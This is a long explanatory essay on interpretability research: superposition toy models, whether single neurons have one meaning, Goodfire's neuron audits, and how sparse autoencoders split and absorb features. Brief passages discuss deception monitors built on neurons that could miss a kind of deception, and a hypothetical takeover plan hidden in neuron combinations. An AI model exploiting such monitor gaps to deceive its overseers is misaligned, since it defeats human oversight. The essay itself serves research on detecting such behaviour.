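Interference is much milder in a large layer. Two random directions in a layer of 3,072 neurons typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But small errors add up when many features are active, and at a fixed sparsity, a layer with more features has more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore estimate that the number of features a layer can hold at a fixed sparsity grows only in proportion to its number of neurons.

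### What superposition means for groups that fire together

The pentagon concerns directions, but another version of the toy model produced groups of neurons. In this version, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden numbers as well, which makes them neurons in the usual sense. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with five neurons on ten features and examined the best one.

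When features were active at least half the time, every neuron had a single meaning. As the features became sparser, some neurons became polysemantic while others kept a single meaning. When each feature was active at most 4 percent of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each pair stands for a different feature, each neuron belongs to four features.

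*The Story So Far*, a later guide to interpretability on Alexander's blog, uses a similar illustration. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". Each neuron belongs to two concepts. If neuron 1 fires, the input could contain a cat or a chair, and finding out which requires checking the other neurons. A cat on a chair activates all three neurons, so anyone who simply checks which pairs are active would wrongly conclude that the input also contains bread.

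Weights can solve this particular problem. If each concept adds 1 to both of its neurons, the cat on the chair gives activations of (2, 1, 1). We can then read bread as half of neuron 2 plus half of neuron 3 minus half of neuron 1, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. This works because there are no more concepts than neurons, which also means it isn't yet superposition.

Four neurons form six pairs, and each pair can stand for a different concept. If the concepts on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 3 and 4 are both present, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1). The concepts on neurons 1 and 3 and on neurons 2 and 4 produce the same activations, so no choice of weights can separate the two cases. A direction is more informative than a list of neurons, but once there are more features than neurons, even directions can't distinguish every combination.

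Which features share neurons also depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on some features that always appeared together and others that never did. Features that appeared together tended to lie at right angles to each other. If there wasn't enough room, they lay side by side or merged into one. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions, which would cause the most interference if they did appear together.

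If trained networks behave like this, misreadings should be rare on ordinary inputs and more common on unusual combinations. Testing the dog group on photographs of one object at a time would never reveal them. A better test would use many photographs, each showing a dog with a different object, particularly objects that seldom appear with dogs.

Sharing also makes it harder to study the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection stands for 25 possible relationships. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this problem in a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden numbers. Some of the effective connections between features are useful, while others are by-products of the shared space, like the 0.31 from dog to apple. In two networks trained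 from different random starts, the useful connections were strong in both, but the by-products were unrelated. Comparing networks might therefore help to separate the two kinds of connection, though the paper describes its results as very preliminary.

Interference may also help explain why a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading on their own. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. The Trump neuron in CLIP similarly responded to his associates, but more weakly than to Trump himself. The experiment also showed that a network can both store features in superposition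 and compute with them.

### What the toy model can establish

The toy model proves that superposition can occur. It arises during training without being built in, provided there are more useful features than neurons, the features are sparse enough, and a nonlinear function can remove some of the interference. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of the results. Redwood's team found that the boundaries between the arrangements depended heavily on which nonlinear function the network used, so the exact numbers shouldn't be expected to carry over to other networks.

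Some of the conditions are plausible for real networks, because many features are rare. Most photographs contain no dog's head, and most pieces of text don't mention any particular person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are good candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If so, "dog" might be in superposition in a general language model but have dedicated neurons in a network trained to distinguish a hundred breeds.

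Elhage and colleagues decided in advance what the features in their data were, made them sparse and supplied more of them than the network had room for. The experiment therefore can't show that real networks represent more features than they have neurons, or even that their activity consists of separate features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) also note in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the original experiments used unlimited fresh data and so didn't cover networks that memorise a limited training set.

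The task was also artificial, because the network had to rebuild every feature as accurately as possible, so any leftover interference counted as an error. A real network may be able to ignore small errors that don't affect its answer. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that the toy model is probably wrong about this in an important way, because sparse autoencoders that round small activations down to zero do better than ones that don't.

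Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear how much of their toy model applies to real networks. They expect superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. Their main evidence is that the model fits what researchers had already seen. InceptionV1, for example, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. The toy model predicts this, but it's weak evidence for superposition in particular, because people may also find it harder to recognise what later neurons respond to.

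## The cat-and-car neuron and the case for reading single neurons

Toy models can only show that superposition is possible. Researchers often cited two findings from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the dog-head circuit, as evidence that real networks use superposition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published both in *Zoom In* in 2020. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote that they had misread both, and that most neurons in today's networks can be understood one at a time.

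### The two findings from 2020

One neuron is known as 4e:55, after its layer and its number within that layer. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as proof that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. If such neurons are common, nobody can understand a network by reading one neuron at a time, and it makes sense to separate the mixed concepts first, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

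The other was a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. This looked like stronger evidence for superposition. A neuron can respond to several things for many reasons, but here the network apparently had a neuron just for cars and then mixed its signal into other neurons to save space. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019. Cammarata says he never saw another like it and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

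### A V shape

In the essay, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of cat and car pictures and asking, for a few seconds, what one thing they might have in common. His answer, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is that 4e:55 is a V-shape neuron. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

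The pool tables and bullet trains are the most persuasive evidence for the V shape, because nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron would have predicted them. But people are good at finding a theme once they look for one, and Olah and colleagues had considered a shared property in 2020 and rejected it. It is also less obvious how a V would explain the response to cat legs. A better test would use many V shapes on unrelated objects, along with cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V, and measure how much of the neuron's activity depends on the shape.

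Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than "V-shape neuron" suggests. A neuron that responded equally to any V would have a single meaning, but one that responds mostly to cats and cars because they have similar outlines is still polysemantic in the usual sense, even though the combination isn't arbitrary. You can't tell from the neuron's activity alone whether the picture contains a cat.

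### The car among the dog neurons

Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is easier to state exactly. Spreading a car over dog neurons saves space only if some later neuron can recover it. Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 0.4 each, while a dog raises just one of them, by 1. A later neuron could compute

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 1),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the three dog neurons. It would output 0.2 for the car and 0 for the dog, so the car would have survived its passage through the dog neurons.

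Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has no such neuron for the car and that "nothing reads that combination". He now thinks the car detector feeds the dog neurons because they are generalising or building something larger out of parts. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A pose neuron would take input from both car and dog detectors. Because the network was trained on about a hundred breeds of dog, a researcher who looked at the pictures that activate such a neuron might easily mistake it for a dog neuron.

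If Cammarata is right about the missing reader, the circuit that the word "superposition" was introduced to describe isn't an example of it. Superposition could still occur elsewhere in that network or in others.

### The same network at different sizes

Cammarata tested the theory more directly by training versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. But he found the networks broadly legible at every size. Small networks had coarser concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. In larger networks, several more specific neurons replaced it.

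This is better evidence than the V shape, because the two explanations predict different results and only one prediction came true. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as legible, and an image classifier may need far fewer concepts than a language model.

The clean network produced by the improved architecture shows that the mixtures were avoidable, but the original network might still have used superposition, so Cammarata retrained the original architecture too. Its deep layers came out messy again, and he followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret through training. They expanded to cover neighbouring concepts instead of picking up random ones. He attributes the mess to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made it look worse.

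He calls this growth recursive generalization. The neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself" is his standard example.

Some neurons that look polysemantic respond to inputs that all share one property. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on strings in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random characters. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. The neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is different, because the phrase doesn't contain "iy". Each step in its development makes sense, but the final inputs have no single property in common. Recursive generalization explains how such a neuron acquired several meanings, but anyone using it as a detector still has to deal with all of them.

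### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either positive or negative. A ReLU neuron has only a positive end, but neurons in models like Qwen multiply two quantities:

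a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

Here g (the "gate") and u are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into something close to zero. If the gate is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, so the activation is about 2.64 when u is 1.5 and −2.64 when u is −1.5. If the gate is −2, SiLU gives only about −0.24, so the activation is small for either value of u.

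A neuron of this kind can therefore fire strongly at either a positive or a negative pole, and what it responds to at each may be unrelated. If a neuron responds to dogs at its positive pole and tax law at its negative pole, auditing poles would give two clean poles, while auditing neurons might give one polysemantic neuron. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent in this respect, about 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole.

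The percentages also depend on whether weak activations are counted. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so an audit that included weak activations would find several related subjects instead of one. Some neurons also appeared to have extra roles because the auditing tool considered only the text before a word. It missed, for example, that the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word will be "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

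He advises against taking any of these figures too seriously. He had removed the overall score from a draft but put it back because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

Cammarata contrasts the 90 percent with his own 2023 project at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the older one is a share of neurons, while the newer one is a share of poles. The standards also differ. The 2023 project judged neurons by explanations GPT-4 had written for them, so a neuron with an obvious meaning could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. To pass the new audit, a neuron needs one main job but can have offshoots. thezvi makes the same complaint about the comparison.

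Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, with modern tools. He estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, far smaller than the increase from 1.7 percent. The neurons haven't changed, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard. It is unclear how much comes from each, and that greatly affects how impressive the result is.

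### Goodfire's November study

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), and it planned to spend the new funds partly on its core product and on partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. Goodfire was not committed to single neurons at first. An earlier tool, described in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* and since withdrawn, let users adjust autoencoder features, which the company said were often associated with specific neurons or groups of neurons.

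On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its MLP neurons are divided into blocks and only some of the blocks run for any given token.

They first asked how many activations the model needs. Each time the model ran, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of its expert neurons' activations to zero. Its loss, the average prediction error that training reduces, rose by only 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for instance, would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6 percent less probability.

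The set of surviving neurons changes from one run to the next, because a neuron that is weak on one piece of text may be among the strongest on another. The result therefore means that a neuron matters mostly when it fires strongly, not that 92.2 percent of the neurons are useless. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of only those extremes can still cover most of what a neuron does.

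Tigges and colleagues next looked at each neuron's role. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a neuron and check whether they share a subject. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few modes, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

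A mode is not quite the same as a concept. The café network's discount neuron has two meanings if we sort its inputs by subject, but it could have just one mode, because it always lowers the bill. Counting modes is close to defining features by what the network computes, and it makes some neurons look simpler than they would with a definition based on human concepts.

Finally, the team had AI agents write a description of each neuron in ordinary language and tested the descriptions in three ways:

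- **Prediction.** A model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model worse, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be recovered at all.
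- **Writing new text.** Using the description, an agent wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is the easiest of these to pass. Random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, so a vague description may be enough. False alarms also matter more when firing is rare, as they did for the dog neurons. If a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages, and predictions based on its description are right for 95 percent of the passages where it fires and 95 percent of those where it doesn't, only 16 percent of the predictions that it will fire would be right.

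A vague description makes the simulation test harder to pass, because the guesses must be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. Writing text that sets a new record for the neuron's activation shows that the description identifies something the neuron responds to very strongly. The neuron may still respond to other things that the description leaves out.

Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing.

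Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. Researchers had turned to autoencoders partly because they expected a circuit of neurons to need far more parts. Arora and colleagues report that neurons are just as sparse a basis, meaning a circuit needs no more neurons than autoencoder features. The neurons in a small circuit could still be hard to interpret.

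### What a neuron adds

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by Anthropic, approach the question from the output side. An MLP neuron has many inputs but only one way to affect the residual stream. It adds

a × w,

where a is its activation and w is a fixed list of numbers, its output vector. Whatever made the neuron fire, it adds a larger or smaller amount of the same vector, or subtracts it if a is negative.

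*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". It does this when its activation is negative, by subtracting its vector. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

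Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The 1 percent is much lower than other estimates of polysemanticity partly because it measures how neurons affect the model's output, not what they fire on. The John neuron passes this test despite firing on two unrelated subjects. The test is the right one for predicting what a neuron will make the model write, but the John neuron's activity alone still doesn't show whether a text is about the Bible.

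Shone and Dunlap also examined facts, which are a harder case for reading single neurons. Changing one neuron usually doesn't make a model get a fact wrong, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that facts are spread over many neurons in an unreadable form. Shone and Dunlap agreed that facts are spread out, but found that the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how each one contributed.

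Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work in their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything or labelling any examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training.

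Neurons did better at steering than at detection, which fits the example of John. If a neuron's output is cleaner than its inputs, it should be more reliable for steering a model towards a concept than for detecting that concept.

### How loose is "one meaning"?

The first reactions to the essay varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in the history of science. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was excited too, but he warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means. Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic.

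Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to the International Business Times. He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata anticipated this objection, and doesn't think much depends on where one draws the line. He cares more about why concepts share a neuron. If a neuron has two or three related meanings, he thinks grouping them is probably useful to the network. This is a good reply if the question is how networks learn, because explaining why related concepts share a neuron would take a different theory from explaining why unrelated ones do. It helps less with practical uses. If a neuron for lying also fires weakly for fiction, a monitor built on it will raise false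 alarms about fiction, however natural the connection is.

People may also find meaning in nearly anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even in the top sentences for most random directions in BERT. An auditor who reports the share of neurons that seem to have one main job should therefore judge random directions in the same way, for comparison. This problem is less of a risk for Goodfire's November tests than for the October audit, because a pattern that exists only in the annotator's mind should not help anyone simulate a neuron.

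*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to both Goodfire pieces, raises a concern about the choice of text. Researchers originally studied the insides of language models partly because the models sometimes do unexpected things in new situations, and descriptions that work well on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. BERT's neuron 221 illustrates the problem, since its apparent meaning changed with the collection of sentences. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the major AI companies can check whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

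Liu and colleagues had also argued, in January 2026, that methods which explain a neuron in a single pass struggle when it responds to several concepts. They used several cooperating AI agents instead. They agree with Cammarata that older explanations were poor, but they still considered polysemanticity widespread, whereas Cammarata expects better explanations to show that a neuron mostly has a single job.

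### Readable neurons and unreadable combinations

Nanda's other worry is that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if nearly every neuron is readable. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Someone who had labelled both correctly would still miss the plan.

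A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, so a complete dictionary of single neurons explains very little about what all the combinations do. Most pairs presumably do nothing special, and researchers can use the weights to see which neurons feed the same later neuron, but they still have to work out what that later neuron does with those inputs.

Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each solved part limits what the others could be. He expects this to be easier in larger models, because their neurons are more specialized and each has more neighbours that constrain its meaning. He thinks it may be easier to map the whole network and then look for deception than to search for deception directly, since a model's deceptive behaviour probably has many parts that a person wouldn't think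 to look for. He calls the strongest form of this hope highly speculative.

This could turn out to be right, but the results so far don't give the guarantee Nanda wants. The simulations in Goodfire's study recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage when they replaced one neuron at a time. Nobody has shown that the errors would stay small if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once. The study also concentrates on strong activations. Discarding the weak ones has little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on something rare, just as overall accuracy hid a large effect when researchers ablated the bed unit in a scene classifier.

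### What happens to the groups

A network can still represent concepts with groups of neurons when its single neurons are readable. In the invented dog layer, every neuron had a clear meaning, but none detected dogs. A network without a dog neuron has to represent dogs with a combination of neurons, even if none of them is polysemantic. CLIP represented Mike Pence partly through a neuron for Donald Trump, and Shone and Dunlap's facts depend on many neurons at once. Goodfire's sparsity result also leaves room for groups, because if 4,000 neurons in a layer are active, the strongest 7.8 percent still amount to 312 neurons.

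Concepts may depend more on groups of neurons in some layers than in others. Gurnee and colleagues concluded in 2023 that early layers represent many features with small combinations of neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to a single, more abstract feature, such as the language of the text. A researcher who sampled mostly from middle layers would therefore see a stronger case for reading single neurons than one who sampled from early layers.

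Superposition may also survive in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it there but not among the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that the stream needs far more compression. In GPT-2 small, the 12 MLPs have 36,864 neurons in total, and all of them write to a stream of only 768 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. She also thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need directions for the stream. Similarly, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLPs fairly tractable already but thinks the residual stream and attention will each need its own method, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

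The recent work does challenge one version of the group view, in which the neurons in a group mean nothing individually, as in the three-neuron code for cats, chairs and bread. A researcher would learn nothing useful by inspecting the neurons in such a code one by one. But if Cammarata and the others are broadly right, a researcher who finds forty neurons that fire for dogs can examine each one and separate those that respond to fur from those that respond to leashes or lawns.

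## Concepts that do not correspond to one fixed group of neurons

A network may not have one group of neurons for dogs, although sorting forty dog neurons into those for fur, leashes and lawns still assumes that it does. It might have a separate group for each breed, or one group for a dog that is biting and another for a dog being bitten. It may represent some concepts as positions on a curve, and compute others without any part of the calculation standing for the concept.

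### One dog feature or one per breed

How finely a sparse autoencoder divides a concept such as "dog" depends partly on the size of its dictionary, the list of directions it learns. The researcher chooses that size in advance. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention an early autoencoder with one feature for Base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. A "dog" feature might similarly split into features for "poodle", "greyhound" and other breeds.

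*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied splitting using a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. One Gemma Scope autoencoder had one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". A split like this does little harm, because the two features can be combined into a general "starts with L" detector.

The paper's main and more troublesome finding is that penalizing an autoencoder for each active feature can stop a general feature from firing on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a network represents every dog with a direction d and adds a second direction g for greyhounds, so a greyhound's activation vector is d + g. An autoencoder with separate features for d and g uses both for a greyhound. If it instead learns d + g as a single greyhound feature, it uses only one and still makes no error,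 but its dog feature then fires for every breed except greyhounds. With a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, this change lowers the total penalty for a greyhound from 0.2 to 0.1.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They first produced it in a toy autoencoder with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the unit for the general feature did not activate if the specific feature was present.

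They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. To check whether the "short" feature also represented the first letter, they ablated it while the model was naming that letter, which had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

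Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It is hard to notice because the S feature's strongest activations would all look right. If a feature for deception had a gap like this, a monitor built on it could miss one specific kind of deception every time.

However, a linear probe on the model's own activations still classified "short" as a word starting with S. The network may therefore have a single direction for the concept even though the autoencoder doesn't. If so, absorption is a fault in the autoencoder's dictionary and doesn't show how the network represents the concept.

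### Dictionaries that disagree

Larger dictionaries can contain concepts that smaller ones miss, as well as finer divisions of the same concepts, so a small dictionary is not simply a summary of a larger one. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured how well the result reconstructed the activations. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed the information they carried. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while one with 768 had nothing similar.

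Larger dictionaries also contained features for combinations of concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, although the network itself uses the six separate ones.

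To look for such combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that the first had learned. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the original directions.

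The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders of the same size on the same model and data, changing only those numbers. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features were shared. With about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

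Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so they weren't just noise. Older autoencoder designs that use ReLU agreed more with one another, and earlier studies of small dictionaries had found over 90 percent agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provides the best evidence that features form one underlying list. It predicts that larger dictionaries should recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained on different collections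 of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. The figure was usually close to zero for a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

They also found that a lost general feature can return. In the dictionary of 512 features, a feature for text starting with "a" was active on 96 percent of the examples starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature was active on only 24 percent, because a separate "ab" feature had absorbed part of its direction. In the largest dictionaries, the general feature recovered. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it.

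These findings conflict less than they seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2 percent of a dictionary of 131,072. Two large dictionaries could both contain all of these common features and disagree about most of the rest. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the features that fired most often tended to appear in every run, though with many exceptions. On this reading, a "dog" feature is probably fairly stable across runs, while the way dogs are divided into breeds may vary. But nobody has shown that the stability found in embedding models carries over to models that write text, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries.

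### Days of the week on a circle

A concept can have a definite place in activation space without having its own direction. For example, the seven days of the week could be spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is 51.4 degrees further around than the last, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A ReLU neuron that followed the first coordinate would be active for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and a researcher might label it "start of the week", although it supplies one coordinate for all seven days. The circle is convenient for arithmetic because moving two days ahead is always a turn of 103 degrees, so going from Saturday to Monday needs no special rule.

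*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent some concepts as points around a circle. The researchers grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In both models, the days of the week and the months lay around a circle in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century did too.

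Any two features can be plotted on a plane, so the researchers needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. A set of dog breeds with one direction each would be reducible, because a dog normally has only one breed. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked between 9th and 28th of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility.

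The researchers then gave models 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, the models answered 125 and 143 correctly. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the point for the day in the question to the position of another day, and set everything else they had recorded at that word to its average. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the other day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. When the researchers tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

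They also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

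Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did. When the model had to predict the hour at which a train leaves, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day outside the circle.

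Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They point out that the days are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might behave differently. Part of the abrupt switching between days also came from the model's scores for the days' names, though some remained when they excluded those scores.

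### Whether curves refute the linear view

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, so a curved representation can refute one without refuting another. For example, a circular representation of the days of the week contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction, but not the claim that features combine by addition.

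Even the first claim may hold in this case. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), ordered circles like the one for months can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features, because the arrangement reflects patterns in the data. Each month would then have its own direction, and the directions of related months would be closer together. Gupta and colleagues' seven states fit this explanation fairly well.

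Continuous quantities are harder to reconcile with the linear hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats curved representations, or manifolds, as outside that hypothesis. When the researchers moved activations along these curves, the model's descriptions of temperatures and its names for colours changed smoothly. This is suggestive, but Gupta and colleagues found that even weekdays look smooth when researchers steer close to the output, so the result needs checking at earlier layers.

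*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model uses a curve, built by many attention heads together, to track the number of characters in a line. One could also describe this with a list of features, each active over a certain range of lengths. The paper considers the two descriptions equivalent in some cases, though the curve can make the calculation easier to follow. Someone who knew only the list might see a dozen unrelated groups of neurons and miss that they measure one quantity.

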